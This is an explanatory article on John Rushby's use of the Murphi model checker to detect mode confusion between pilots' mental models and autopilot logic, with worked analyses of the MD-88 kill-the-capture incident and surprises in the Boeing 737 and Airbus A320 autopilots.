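# John Rushby's work on mode confusion and automation surprises

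## Automation surprises, mental models and model checking

John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. He works on formal methods, in which researchers describe systems in mathematical logic and use software to calculate how those systems can behave. Between 1999 and 2002, Rushby and a few colleagues used these methods to study how autopilots do things that airline pilots don't expect, a problem that mostly psychologists had studied before.

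A modern autopilot has many modes, which are settings that determine how it responds to events and commands. In one mode the aircraft climbs at a fixed rate, say 2,000 feet per minute. In another it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed steady, and in a third it stays at its present altitude. Pilots choose most modes with buttons and dials, but the autopilot also changes some modes without a command. Much of Rushby's work concerns altitude capture, a function that makes such a change to level the aircraft off at an altitude the pilot has selected. If the pilot has "armed" this function, meaning set it to engage, the autopilot leaves its climbing mode and begins to level off as the aircraft nears the selected altitude. Turning a dial just after this change can have a very different effect from turning it the same way just before. Pilots call a departure from the assigned altitude an altitude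 bust. It is dangerous because air traffic control may have given the neighbouring airspace to another aircraft.

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. Rushby took the term from Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who used it as the title of a 1997 handbook chapter. Mode confusion is an automation surprise that arises because the system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes.

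Both definitions depend on what the operator expects, and psychologists explain such expectations by mental models, the simplified pictures of a system's behaviour that operators use to predict it. Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, credits Philip Johnson-Laird with establishing how much such models guide the way people interact with the world, and Donald Norman with applying the idea to the users of machines. He also cites Kenneth Craik's 1943 warning that a mental model is an imitation and will sometimes fail because its properties differ from those of the real thing. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, still trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models, and expect more of it as systems grow more complex.

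After a crash at Nagoya in Japan, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began a study of how crews work with flight deck automation, which it published in 1996. A joint working group of the FAA and the industry returned to the subject in 2013. Drawing on 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 incident reports, it found that mode confusion errors were still occurring, according to *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022). Estimating a rate requires asking pilots. For *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, whose answers came to about three automation surprises per pilot per year. This count includes more than mode confusion. Fewer than one in ten of the surprises they reviewed had put the aircraft into an undesired state. These figures are rough because they rely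 on memory. In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, Hörhager (2025) examined 496 reports that pilots sent to NASA between 2017 and 2024 and found altitude violations and unstable approaches among the automation problems, but did not give a separate share for mode confusion.

### State machines and model checking

Rushby represents both the autopilot and the mental model as state machines so that a computer can compare them. A state machine describes a system as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another.

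Suppose a desk lamp has one button, an energy-saving timer and three states: off, on and standby. Pressing the button when the lamp is off turns it on. After an hour, the timer moves the lamp to standby and the light goes out. Pressing the button in standby moves the lamp to off.

| State of the lamp | Light | If someone presses the button | If the timer runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | dark | goes to on | no change |
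| On | lit | goes to off | goes to standby |
| Standby | dark | goes to off | no change |

The lamp's owner has a simpler but sensible mental model with two states, dark and lit. In this model, the button switches between the two states, and the timer changes lit to dark. The owner cannot see the difference between off and standby, because the lamp is dark in both.

The two machines can be compared by running them side by side and applying each event to both the lamp and the mental model. They agree if the lamp is in its "on" state exactly when the mental model is in its "lit" state. This condition must hold in every reachable state, so it is called an invariant.

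Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a described system for violations of a stated property. Here the search begins with the lamp off and the mental model dark, which satisfies the invariant. A press changes these to on and lit, and if the timer then runs out, they become standby and dark. The invariant holds in both cases. Another press takes the lamp from standby to off but the mental model from dark to lit, which violates the invariant. The owner pressed the button to get light, and the lamp stayed dark. The tool prints the sequence of events that led to the violation (press, timer, press), called the error trace.

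Suppose the manufacturer changes the last row of the table so that a press in standby turns the lamp on. The search then finds only three joint states: off with dark, on with lit, and standby with dark. Every event in any of these states leads to one of the three, so the search stops and reports no error. Although the search is finite, it covers the infinitely many possible sequences of presses and timeouts, because none of them can reach any other joint state.

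Rushby and his colleagues ran their searches with Murphi (written Murφ in the papers), a state exploration tool from David Dill's group at Stanford University. The analyst lists the variables that make up a state and writes rules, each giving an action and when it can occur. Murphi fires the rules in different orders, backtracking to try the alternatives. It checks the invariants in each state it reaches and prints an error trace if one fails. Rushby follows common usage in calling Murphi a model checker. Strictly, the term means a tool that tests a system against a formula in temporal logic, which expresses what will always or eventually be true, and Murphi does not do this. Engineers were by then routinely applying Murphi to hardware and communication protocols with tens of millions of reachable states, so the size of an autopilot's mode logic was not a serious obstacle.

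### Rushby's proposal

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) proposes modelling an autopilot and its pilot like the lamp and its owner in the example above. One state machine describes how the autopilot changes modes, and another describes a mental model that a pilot might plausibly hold. An invariant specifies which states of the two machines correspond, and the model checker searches for any sequence of pilot actions and flight events that breaks the correspondence. An error trace gives the designer a concrete scenario to work on. The designer may then change the autopilot's behaviour or give the pilot better cues. If the design can't change, the airline can revise its manuals and training.

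Nobody can copy a pilot's mental model directly into a state machine. Psychologists can elicit an individual's mental model with questionnaires and observation, but Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, point out that comparing a design with one person's mental model yields information only about that person. They want to know whether the design itself is prone to mode confusion, so they use a generic but plausible mental model built from manuals, displays and simple expectations, such as "this button should behave like a toggle". Training manuals are a natural source because part of their purpose is to give pilots an adequate mental model.

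Whether this is good enough depends on what causes automation surprises. If they mostly came from individual pilots' odd misconceptions, a generic mental model would miss them. Rushby holds that most surprises reported in the literature come instead from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. The unrepaired lamp, unlike the repaired one, is an example, because even an attentive owner who goes by the light alone cannot predict what its button will do. But Rushby's claim about the literature is a strong one, and much of the method's value depends on it.

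### Simulator trials and exhaustive search

Designers could already look for automation surprises by having test pilots fly a simulator or prototype. Rushby grants that a test pilot may represent an airline pilot more accurately than a hypothetical mental model written as a state machine. But he objects that trials allow only a limited number of flights, which cover a small fraction of the ways pilot and autopilot can interact. A model checker uses a simple model of the pilot and examines all the interactions. In the lamp example, a tester who spent an afternoon clicking the button on and off would find nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when someone waits an hour and then presses the button again.

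Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, identify a further problem with trials, which is that somebody has to choose the scenarios and know which behaviours to look for. Trials are therefore unlikely to cover a surprise that no designer has imagined. They also come late, because questionnaires, simulator experiments and incident reports all require an aircraft, or at least a prototype, whereas an analyst can write a state machine as soon as the designers have decided how the modes should work. Before a prototype exists, human-factors knowledge enters a design mostly through guidelines and informal review. Crow and colleagues want to add analysis to these reviews. They take the distinction from the certification guidance for airborne software, in which a review gives a qualitative judgement and an analysis gives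 evidence that others can repeat.

Rushby argues that a complete search of a crude model is worth more than a partial search of the real system, because it generally detects more problems in hardware and protocol design. In those fields, however, both parties to the interaction are machines, which engineers can describe as exactly as they like. Extending the claim to cockpits, where one party is human, was an extrapolation in 1999. Rushby proposes model checking only as an addition to trials with human operators. He suggests it may catch some problems that trials miss and catch others earlier or more cheaply.

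### Why a crude description can be enough

Real autopilots handle numerical values such as altitudes, speeds and rates of climb, and a description that included every value could have far too many states to search, or infinitely many. Rushby answers that he is trying to refute a design, not verify it. Proving that an autopilot can never surprise its pilot would require a faithful description of everything that might matter, but finding a surprise requires only enough detail for it to show up. An analyst looking for mode confusion can therefore describe the changes between modes and ignore how the aircraft flies within each of them. The analyst can also leave out the exact altitude, because altitude capture depends only on whether the aircraft is at the selected altitude, close to it, or neither. In the Airbus A320 analysis, Crow and colleagues likewise record only whether the aircraft's speed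 is above or below the relevant limit.

Simplification can go wrong in two ways, one less serious than the other. The less serious is to leave out constraints, which gives the described system more possible behaviours than the real one. The table for the lamp omits the timer's one-hour duration, so in the described lamp the timer may run out the instant after a press. Rushby's autopilot descriptions are loose in the same way and even permit physically impossible sequences, such as an aircraft that arrives at an altitude and only afterwards comes near it. Leaving out constraints is safe when checking safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, because if a search through too many behaviours finds no violation, a search through fewer of them would not either. This reasoning fails for claims that something good will eventually happen. The extra behaviours also cause an occasional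 false alarm, an error trace that could not occur in flight, and the analyst then adds detail until it disappears.

The other way is to leave out part of what the system can do. An analyst who describes only mode changes will never find a surprise that arises inside a mode, and a report of "no error found" then covers only what the description contains. This is tolerable when the aim is to find faults, because however much the description omits, engineers can replay the events of an error trace on a simulator and see whether the surprise is real. A clean result deserves more caution because it does not show that the autopilot is free of surprises.

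### The order of the papers

Rushby first presented the method in June 1999, at a workshop on human error and system development in Liège, Belgium. His example was an altitude capture problem on the MD-88 airliner that NASA had observed in a simulator study. He wrote a shorter account for avionics engineers with Judith Crow of SRI and Everett Palmer of NASA, who had reported the original incident. It appeared at a conference in St. Louis that October.

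In September 2000, in Toulouse, Crow, Rushby and the psychologist Denis Javaux presented their analysis of the A320, which also drew on Javaux's work on how pilots' mental models simplify with experience. In October, Rushby presented an analysis of a third autopilot at a meeting in Pisa. The paper, *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001), describes it only as the autopilot of one of the most widely deployed commercial aircraft types. Rushby identified the aircraft as the Boeing 737 in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, an invited paper for the SAFECOMP conference in Budapest in September 2001. That paper reviews the three analyses and proposes using the method while a system is still being designed.

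The journal version of the Liège paper appeared last, in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* in February 2002, but it makes the same argument as the 1999 version. At the end, Rushby looks forward to a trial on a more realistic example, although the A320 and 737 papers had already been published.

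## How the method finds a surprise in the MD-88 autopilot

The MD-88 example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The researchers observed five altitude deviations. Everett Palmer's 1995 paper, "Oops, it didn't arm", describes the one Rushby later used.

As Rushby retells it, the crew had broken off a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed the altitude capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to the mode that holds the airspeed steady, and the capture stayed armed. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level off, and a tenth of a second after that the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft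 climbed through 5,000 feet at that rate. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed. When he turned the wheel, he cancelled a levelling-off that was already under way. Palmer called this the "kill-the-capture bust". Rushby prefers "kill-the-capture surprise", since the problem exists whether or not the aircraft ends up at the wrong altitude. According to New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree*, Palmer concluded that the crews apparently knew what the aircraft was doing but not what the automation was doing. He wanted a display of the aircraft's predicted vertical path instead of cryptic mode labels.

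### Two modes with nearly the same name

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs or holds its altitude. It can be VERT SPD (climb at a set rate), IAS (climb at a steady indicated airspeed) or ALT HLD (hold altitude). Separately, the ALT capture mode is either armed or not.

The autopilot has a fourth pitch mode, confusingly named ALT CAP, which it enters on its own to level the aircraft off when the ALT capture mode is armed. Entering ALT CAP disarms the ALT capture mode.

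Before the autopilot enters ALT CAP, a pilot can switch between VERT SPD and IAS, or turn their dials, and change only how the aircraft climbs. Afterwards, the same action takes the autopilot out of ALT CAP and leaves the aircraft climbing without limit, because altitude capture is no longer armed. The cockpit display shows the change to ALT CAP, where the ARM window goes from "ALT" to blank and the pitch window shows "ALT CAP".

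### The autopilot and the pilot in three variables

Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables. `pitch_mode` has four possible values (`vert_speed`, `ias`, `alt_hold` and `alt_cap`), and `capture_armed` is true or false. He omits speeds, climb rates and altitudes.

The mental model needs only one variable, `ideal_capture`, which is true when the pilot believes that the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. The pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and the capture sets whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, the capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot cancels it. The model omits ALT CAP, which is not a fault in itself, because a pilot may know about ALT CAP and reasonably regard it as the autopilot's way of carrying out the capture.

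Six rules change the variables. Rushby writes the pilot's actions in capitals and the flight events in lower case.

| Rule | Meaning | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAS | pilot selects a climb at steady airspeed | `pitch_mode` becomes `ias` | none |
| VSPD | pilot selects a climb at a set rate | `pitch_mode` becomes `vert_speed` | none |
| HLD | pilot selects altitude hold | `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_hold` | none |
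| ALT CAPTURE | pilot presses the capture button | `capture_armed` flips | `ideal_capture` flips |
| near | aircraft nears the selected altitude | if `capture_armed` is true, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_cap` and `capture_armed` becomes false | none |
| arrived | aircraft reaches the selected altitude | if `pitch_mode` is `alt_cap` or `capture_armed` is true, `pitch_mode` becomes `alt_hold` and `capture_armed` becomes false | `ideal_capture` becomes false |

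The autopilot is going to stop at the selected altitude if the capture is armed or if the levelling-off has already begun. The pilot's belief should match this, so the invariant is:

`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

Rushby modelled the pilot's expectation as a second state machine, but he could have written it as a formula in temporal logic. *Designing automation to reduce operator errors* (Leveson and Palmer, 1997), an earlier study of the same incident, describes the pilot as expecting that arming the capture would eventually lead to reaching the altitude and holding it. Temporal logic can express "eventually", but the formula would need an exception for pilots who cancel the capture, which Rushby found hard to state. It would also need some description of an aircraft physically climbing. With a second state machine, cancelling is just another event, and the analyst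 compares modes with modes.

### The first error trace

Murphi searched the combined description and stopped at a violation after three events.

| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | `ideal_capture` | `capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap` | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | `vert_speed` | false | false | false | holds |
| ALT CAPTURE | `vert_speed` | true | true | true | holds |
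| near | `alt_cap` | false | true | true | holds |
| VSPD | `vert_speed` | false | true | false | fails |

The pilot arms the capture, the autopilot starts to level off, and the pilot then selects a vertical speed. The pilot still expects the aircraft to finish leveling off, but it won't. This is essentially what happened in the simulator. The search took 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz Pentium II.

After "near" and until the aircraft arrives, any of the pilot's four actions breaks the invariant. VSPD, IAS and HLD each leave the capture disarmed while the pilot believes it is on. The autopilot has already disarmed the capture by this point, so pressing the capture button to cancel it arms it again, while the pilot believes it is off.

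Rushby knew about this surprise before he wrote the rules, so finding it shows how the method works but not that it can discover new surprises. The attempts to repair the autopilot are a better test.

### Repairing the autopilot

Leveson and Palmer had proposed keeping the ALT capture mode armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude. ALT CAP would then be only the way the autopilot flies the last part of the climb or descent. Rushby turned their proposal into two changes. When the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, the autopilot engages altitude hold (ALT HLD) if the capture is armed, instead of if the pitch mode is ALT CAP. The capture disarms when the autopilot enters ALT HLD, instead of when it enters ALT CAP.

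Murphi found a violation in the repaired version after only two events, ALT CAPTURE and HLD. Every entry into altitude hold now disarms the capture, including one that the pilot commands during the climb. Suppose a crew cleared to 5,000 feet pauses at 3,000 and then resumes the climb. The repaired autopilot would fly through 5,000, although the original would have levelled off there. Rushby inspected Leveson and Palmer's specification and found the same behaviour, so his translation had not introduced it.

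Whether this would surprise a pilot depends on the pilot's mental model. In their conference paper, Rushby and colleagues draw a model in which altitude hold and an active capture exclude each other. A pilot with this model would expect altitude hold to end the capture, which is how the repaired autopilot behaves. In the Murphi analysis, Rushby chose the other model, in which altitude hold only suspends the capture and selecting a climb mode makes it active again. He therefore restored the original HLD rule and kept the rest of the repair.

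The next search ended with the sequence ALT CAPTURE, near, ALT CAPTURE. The pilot arms the capture, the autopilot starts to level off, and the pilot presses the button again to cancel. The second press disarms the capture but leaves the pitch mode in ALT CAP, so the aircraft keeps levelling off. Leveson and Palmer's specification avoids this because their button is pushed in or pulled out instead of toggling. Rushby suspects that their design has a related problem, since the button's position can differ from the autopilot's internal state.

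Rushby saw no obvious best solution and, for simplicity, added a condition, or guard, to the ALT CAPTURE rule so that the autopilot ignores the button during ALT CAP. With this change, Murphi reported no error.

The guard blocks the whole rule, including the part that updates the pilot's belief. The description therefore assumes that the pilot knows the button does nothing during ALT CAP, which is doubtful because the mental model doesn't include ALT CAP. If the guard blocked only the part that updates the autopilot, a pilot who pressed the button would believe that the capture was off while the aircraft continued to level off, and the invariant would fail again. A real design would need a button that locks, or some cue that it is temporarily disabled.

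### Checking the clean result by hand

The three variables have four, two and two possible values, so there are 16 combinations. Murphi reached seven of them, and in each of the seven the pilot's belief has the same value as `capture_armed`.

| `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` and `ideal_capture` both false | `capture_armed` and `ideal_capture` both true |
|---|---|---|
| `vert_speed` | reachable | reachable |
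| `ias` | reachable | reachable |
| `alt_hold` | reachable | reachable |
| `alt_cap` | not reachable | reachable |

The autopilot can enter `alt_cap` only when the capture is armed. In that mode, the guard prevents the button from disarming the capture. Arrival at the altitude does disarm it, but also moves the autopilot to `alt_hold`. The autopilot is therefore never in `alt_cap` with the capture disarmed, and the invariant holds in all seven remaining states.

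Murphi must try every rule in every state to establish that no other state is reachable. Seven states and six rules would make 42 firings, but the guard blocks ALT CAPTURE in the `alt_cap` state. This leaves 7 × 6 − 1 = 41, which matches the count in Murphi's output. The search took 0.23 seconds, and no analysis in the paper took more than a quarter of a second. Rushby put the Murphi source files online, so readers can alter the rules and run the searches themselves.

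### A forgetful pilot and an indicator light

Up to this point the pilot has had a perfect memory. At the suggestion of David Dill, whose group built Murphi, Rushby added a rule named "whoops" that can flip `ideal_capture` at any time. It represents a pilot who misremembers whether the capture is on. Murphi then finds many violations, since a single "whoops" is enough to break the invariant.

Rushby then supposes that the autopilot has a light that is on exactly when the ALT capture mode is armed. Before each action, the pilot looks at the light and corrects her belief to match it. A lapse of memory between actions is harmless if she corrects it before acting, so Rushby now checks her belief only immediately after each of the four pilot actions, instead of in every state. Murphi then finds no errors, provided the guard on the capture button stays in place.

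Readers can also work out the size of this search by hand. Each of the seven autopilot states can now occur with a right or a wrong belief, which makes 14 states. The guard blocks one of the seven rules in two states, so Murphi fires rules 14 × 7 − 2 = 96 times, the largest number Rushby gives for any of his searches.

Rushby remarks that inspection is enough to see that this version must pass. The pilot copies the correct value from the light just before the comparison, so the result follows almost directly from the assumption that she always looks. The same assumption would also remove the kill-the-capture trace from the unrepaired autopilot, because the ARM window already showed whether the capture was armed.

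In the simulator, though, the window went blank only a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel. According to a slide from the University of California, San Diego, *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot looks at the instruments, including the mode display, and reaches for the wheel, and the autopilot changes mode while his hand is on the way. Rushby's rules treat looking at the light and acting as a single step, so nothing can happen in between. The light helps a pilot who has forgotten something. It would not have helped this captain, but keeping the capture armed during ALT CAP would have.

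### Searching with a list instead of a mental model

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, had approached mode confusion by listing design features that tend to cause operator errors. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a later paper from her group by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, gives six categories: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode transitions, lack of appropriate feedback, limits on the operator's authority and unintended side effects. In an indirect mode transition, the automation changes mode without an explicit command from the operator. Leveson and Palmer wrote a formal specification of the relevant part of the MD-88 autopilot and examined it by hand for such transitions. They found the automatic entry into ALT CAP and its confusing effect on the armed capture.

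They did not report that their repair lets altitude hold cancel the capture. Rushby takes this as evidence for automated search, since the example is tiny and two careful people had read it. But he also notes that they had warned that the repair "may violate other goals or desired behaviors of the autoflight system" and left it to the designers to check.

Leveson and Palmer also warned of a problem that Rushby's searches don't detect. If the capture stays armed near the selected altitude, a pilot who selects VERT SPD there may see the autopilot go straight back to ALT CAP, and the two modes could alternate rapidly. They noticed this by thinking about how the autopilot would behave in flight, and suggested that the mode logic might need hysteresis, a margin that prevents it from switching back too readily. Rushby's final description permits the alternation, but his invariant can't express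 the problem. It holds throughout because the pilot correctly expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude.

A list doesn't show which transitions are dangerous and which are harmless. The autopilot in Rushby's final version still enters ALT CAP without a command, so a reviewer looking for indirect transitions would mark that transition again. To decide whether it matters, the reviewer needs some account of what the pilot expects. Rodriguez and colleagues, from Leveson's group, report that the MD-88 study convinced them that analysts needed a simple model of the user's view of the software as well as a specification of the software itself.

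Computers can also help with the lists. In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) used a model checker and a theorem prover to look for error-prone features of the kind Leveson had identified. One task was to find every way the system could enter its default roll mode. They started with 19 known ways and found two more, which people familiar with the specification had overlooked, though neither was surprising in retrospect.

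In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais also modelled the kill-the-capture incident, but without assuming anything about what the captain believed. They used a Petri net, a diagram in which events move tokens from one place to another if certain conditions hold. In their net, reaching the target altitude leads to altitude hold only if the capture is armed or the autopilot is in ALT CAP. After the captain selects a vertical speed, neither is true, so reaching the altitude has no effect and the autopilot's side of the net is stuck. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (2014), they consider the need to assume a mental model a strong limit on Rushby's approach. But their net shows only that the aircraft won't level off. A captain who had deliberately abandoned the capture would want that, so calling it a surprise still requires an assumption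 about what he expected.

### How close the description is to the real autopilot

Rushby writes that he has "no idea" whether his description accurately represents the DC-9 or MD-88 autopilots, and that he wanted only to explain the approach. He clearly made some choices for convenience. For instance, he made the capture button a toggle, whereas the captain in the simulator armed the capture by setting an altitude. He also did not know what altitude hold does to an armed capture on a real aircraft.

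This matters less for the kill-the-capture trace, because a crew had already encountered that surprise in a realistic simulator. The altitude-hold trace shows a flaw in a proposed repair, which a designer could act on without knowing how the existing aircraft behaves. The trace in which a second press fails to stop the levelling-off has the weakest connection to a real cockpit, because it depends on a toggle that Rushby chose himself.

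## The Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 analyses

For the Boeing 737, Rushby could start from tests of the autopilot's actual behaviour. Degani, Heymann and colleagues had worked out how its modes behave through a long series of simulator flights, using simulator time and engineers from an aircraft manufacturer. They reported this work in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (2000).

The pilot can choose between three vertical modes. Hold Altitude keeps the aircraft at its present altitude. Change Level takes it up or down to the altitude the pilot has selected with a dial, which is shown in a window on the control panel. Vertical Speed makes it climb or descend at a chosen rate. In Vertical Speed mode, the aircraft levels off at the selected altitude only if that altitude is "ahead" of it, meaning above it in a climb or below it in a descent. Otherwise it keeps climbing or descending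 without limit.

The autopilot also has a Capture mode which, like ALT CAP on the MD-88, engages automatically to level the aircraft off. The problem arises when a pilot turns the altitude dial during Capture.

### Four settings of the altitude dial

In Rushby's example, the pilot selects a climb of 2,000 feet per minute to 27,000 feet. The autopilot enters Capture at 25,000 feet. As the aircraft passes 26,000 feet, the pilot dials in a new altitude.

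| New altitude (feet) | Ahead of the aircraft, at 26,000? | Ahead of the start of Capture, at 25,000? | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,500 | yes | yes | climbs and levels off at 27,500 |
| 26,500 | yes | yes | climbs and levels off at 26,500 |
| 25,500 | no | yes | turns back, descends and levels off at 25,500 |
| 24,500 | no | no | climbs without limit |

The third column explains the behaviour. The autopilot stores the altitude at which it entered Capture and compares any new setting with that, not with the aircraft's current altitude. If the new setting is ahead of the stored altitude, the aircraft flies to the new setting, even if it has to turn back. Otherwise, the autopilot returns to Vertical Speed mode and the aircraft keeps climbing.

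The stored altitude differs from flight to flight. Degani and colleagues give a formula in which Capture begins when the remaining distance equals v² / (2Ng), where v is the rate of climb, g is the acceleration due to gravity and N is the acceleration of the levelling-off as a fraction of g. Doubling the rate of climb quadruples the distance. For a gentle levelling-off with N at 0.05, a climb of 2,000 feet per minute gives a distance of about 350 feet, so the 2,000-foot distance in Rushby's example is probably exaggerated for clarity. The range of settings that make the aircraft turn back would then be quite narrow on an ordinary flight.

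### Two mental models that fail in opposite directions

The MD-88 description left out altitudes. Here the autopilot's behaviour depends on comparing altitudes, so Rushby included eleven flight levels and let the aircraft move from one to the next. The cockpit display doesn't show whether the autopilot has set a limit to the climb, so the pilot has to infer this. The invariant is that the pilot's inference is correct whenever the autopilot is engaged.

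Rushby tried two mental models. In one, which he calls the folk model, an aircraft in Capture always goes to the altitude in the window. A pilot could easily learn this from experience, since it is right for three of the four settings in the table. Rushby cites work by Denis Javaux and Peter Polson suggesting that pilots' mental models centre on common cases. Murphi explored a few hundred states in a fraction of a second and found the exception, which occurs when the new setting is behind the altitude at which Capture began.

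The other model comes from the manufacturer's training manual. According to the manual, turning the dial during Capture returns the autopilot to Vertical Speed mode, where the usual rule applies. A pilot who has learned this uses the second column of the table and expects an unlimited climb after dialling 25,500 feet, but the aircraft descends to 25,500 feet. Murphi found this surprise after Rushby changed only a couple of lines of the description.

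The only error the folk model can cause is expecting the aircraft to level off when it won't, while the only error the manual's model can cause is expecting an unlimited climb or descent when the aircraft will level off. The folk model's error is more dangerous. Pilots usually dial in an altitude that a controller has assigned, so an aircraft that unexpectedly levels off there is at least where the controller wants it.

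Rushby shows that no compromise between the two models could be right every time. Suppose two aircraft are climbing through 26,000 feet in Capture, and both pilots dial 25,500. The aircraft that entered Capture at 25,000 feet turns back, while the one that entered it at 25,700 feet climbs without limit. Both cockpits show the same mode, altitude and dial setting, so any mental model based on this information gives both pilots the same prediction, which will be wrong for one of them.

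A pilot could get the altitude needed to apply the rule by noticing the change to Capture and reading the altimeter at that moment, but Rushby considers this feasible only in theory. Degani and Heymann explain in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* that the pilot does not know in advance when the change will come, the altitude reading is constantly changing, and no display retains the value afterwards. They conclude that training can't solve the problem, because pilots who knew the rule would still lack the altitude they needed to apply it.

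This is good evidence for Rushby's view that some automation is too badly designed for any plausible mental model to fit, though a single autopilot can't show how common such designs are. It is weaker evidence that model checking discovers surprises, because Degani and Heymann had already described both the turn back and the unlimited climb, and Rushby took the example from them. Murphi's first error trace was also much shorter, and Rushby disabled two rules and narrowed the invariant to get one that resembled his scenarios.

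### The 1989 incident and two redesigns

A crew reported the dangerous version of this surprise to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1989. They were climbing through 26,500 feet to 27,000 when a controller at Memphis told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already in Capture when the first officer dialled 24,000. The aircraft kept climbing, at only about 300 feet per minute because the autopilot had already begun to level off. No altitude warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet. At that rate, the climb from 26,500 feet had taken more than six minutes. Degani and colleagues found several similar reports about the same autopilot.

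The crew called it a design flaw. They wanted logic that would stop the aircraft from climbing above its last assigned altitude after a pilot selects a lower one. Rushby agrees that the design is unacceptable, but objects that their correction would prevent the altitude bust without giving pilots a simple and accurate mental model. He suggests two others:

- a light beside the altitude window that is on whenever the aircraft is going to level off at the selected altitude
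- a change to the autopilot so that turning the dial during Capture puts it in Change Level mode instead of Vertical Speed mode

The change to the autopilot would make the folk model true, since in Change Level mode the aircraft always goes to the altitude in the window. The light would not change the autopilot's behaviour. Pilots would have to turn the dial and then look at the light to learn whether the aircraft was going to level off. Rushby does not report searching either redesign with Murphi.

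### How extending the flaps can start a climb

On the A320, pilots could trigger an automation surprise by extending the flaps. In the autopilot's V/S FPA mode, the pilot commands a vertical speed or flight path angle while the automatic thrust control tries to hold a chosen airspeed. If the two conflict, the vertical speed takes priority, so the aircraft may accelerate in a steep descent even with the engines idling.

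Speed protection limits this. When the airspeed reaches the maximum permitted, the autopilot switches from V/S FPA to one of two "open" modes, which give priority to airspeed and take the aircraft towards the selected altitude. It enters open descent (OP DES) if that altitude is below the aircraft and open climb (OP CLB) if it is above. In most descents the selected altitude is below, and the aircraft continues down at a safe speed.

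Crow and colleagues describe how this goes wrong on an approach to land. Controllers tell the crew to level off, which leaves the aircraft above its normal descent path. When they allow the descent to resume, the crew must descend steeply. Airbus recommends V/S FPA for this, with the selected altitude set to the one the crew would climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft may already be below that altitude. If the crew then extend the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed drops to the limit for extended flaps, and the aircraft is too fast without having accelerated. Because the selected altitude is above the aircraft, the autopilot enters open climb, and the aircraft climbs while the pilots are trying to land.

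To foresee this, a pilot about to extend the flaps would have to remember that doing so lowers the speed limit, that exceeding the limit changes the mode, and that the new mode depends on an altitude set for another purpose. Few pilots would have practised this, because speed protection activates rarely, if ever, in a pilot's lifetime. Still, the surprise occurred several times in airline service. Airbus then offered a replacement in which the autopilot stays in V/S FPA and reduces the commanded vertical speed enough to keep the airspeed within its limit.

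Crow and colleagues checked both designs with Murphi, using six variables and about ten rules. They began with the simple expectation that the autopilot never enters open climb while the aircraft is descending, instead of a full mental model. Murphi found a violation in the old design and none in the replacement. The researchers also tried a generic mental model that omits the change to open climb, reasoning that pilots forget transitions they rarely see. As they expected, it produced the same surprise.

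Crow and colleagues take the clean result as a strong argument for the replacement, but it was almost guaranteed because Airbus had removed the mode change that the invariant forbids. The invariant also can't detect a milder surprise that the replacement might cause, when a pilot commands a steep descent and gets a shallower one. They call the example "an after-the-fact reconstruction of known events" and offer it to show how designers could compare options early on.

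### "No aircraft is present"

Eleven years later, Rushby and three co-authors objected in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems* (Bass, Feigh and colleagues, 2011) that "no aircraft is present" in any of the three analyses. The earlier searches compared the pilot's mental model with the state of the autopilot. Pilots often don't know that state, which is frequently why the aircraft's behaviour surprises them. They see that behaviour on the instruments or feel it in their seats. The objection is a little unfair to the 737 description, which included an aircraft that moved between flight levels, but its invariant also concerned a hidden autopilot variable.

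Adding a realistic aircraft is hard because engineers describe flight with differential equations and need a different set for each configuration, such as flaps extended or retracted. A system that combines continuous motion with discrete modes is called a hybrid system, and exhaustive methods can seldom handle more than five continuous variables. Simulators can handle more, but each run covers only one scenario.

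Bass and colleagues replace the equations with crude relations, such as "if the pitch angle is positive, the altitude rises". They argue that this is enough for studying surprises, because pilots' own mental simulation of the aircraft is fairly crude. As in the earlier descriptions, the relations may permit too much but must not rule out anything a real aircraft can do. They leave out exceptions to the pitch relation, such as an aircraft sinking in a downdraught with its nose up.

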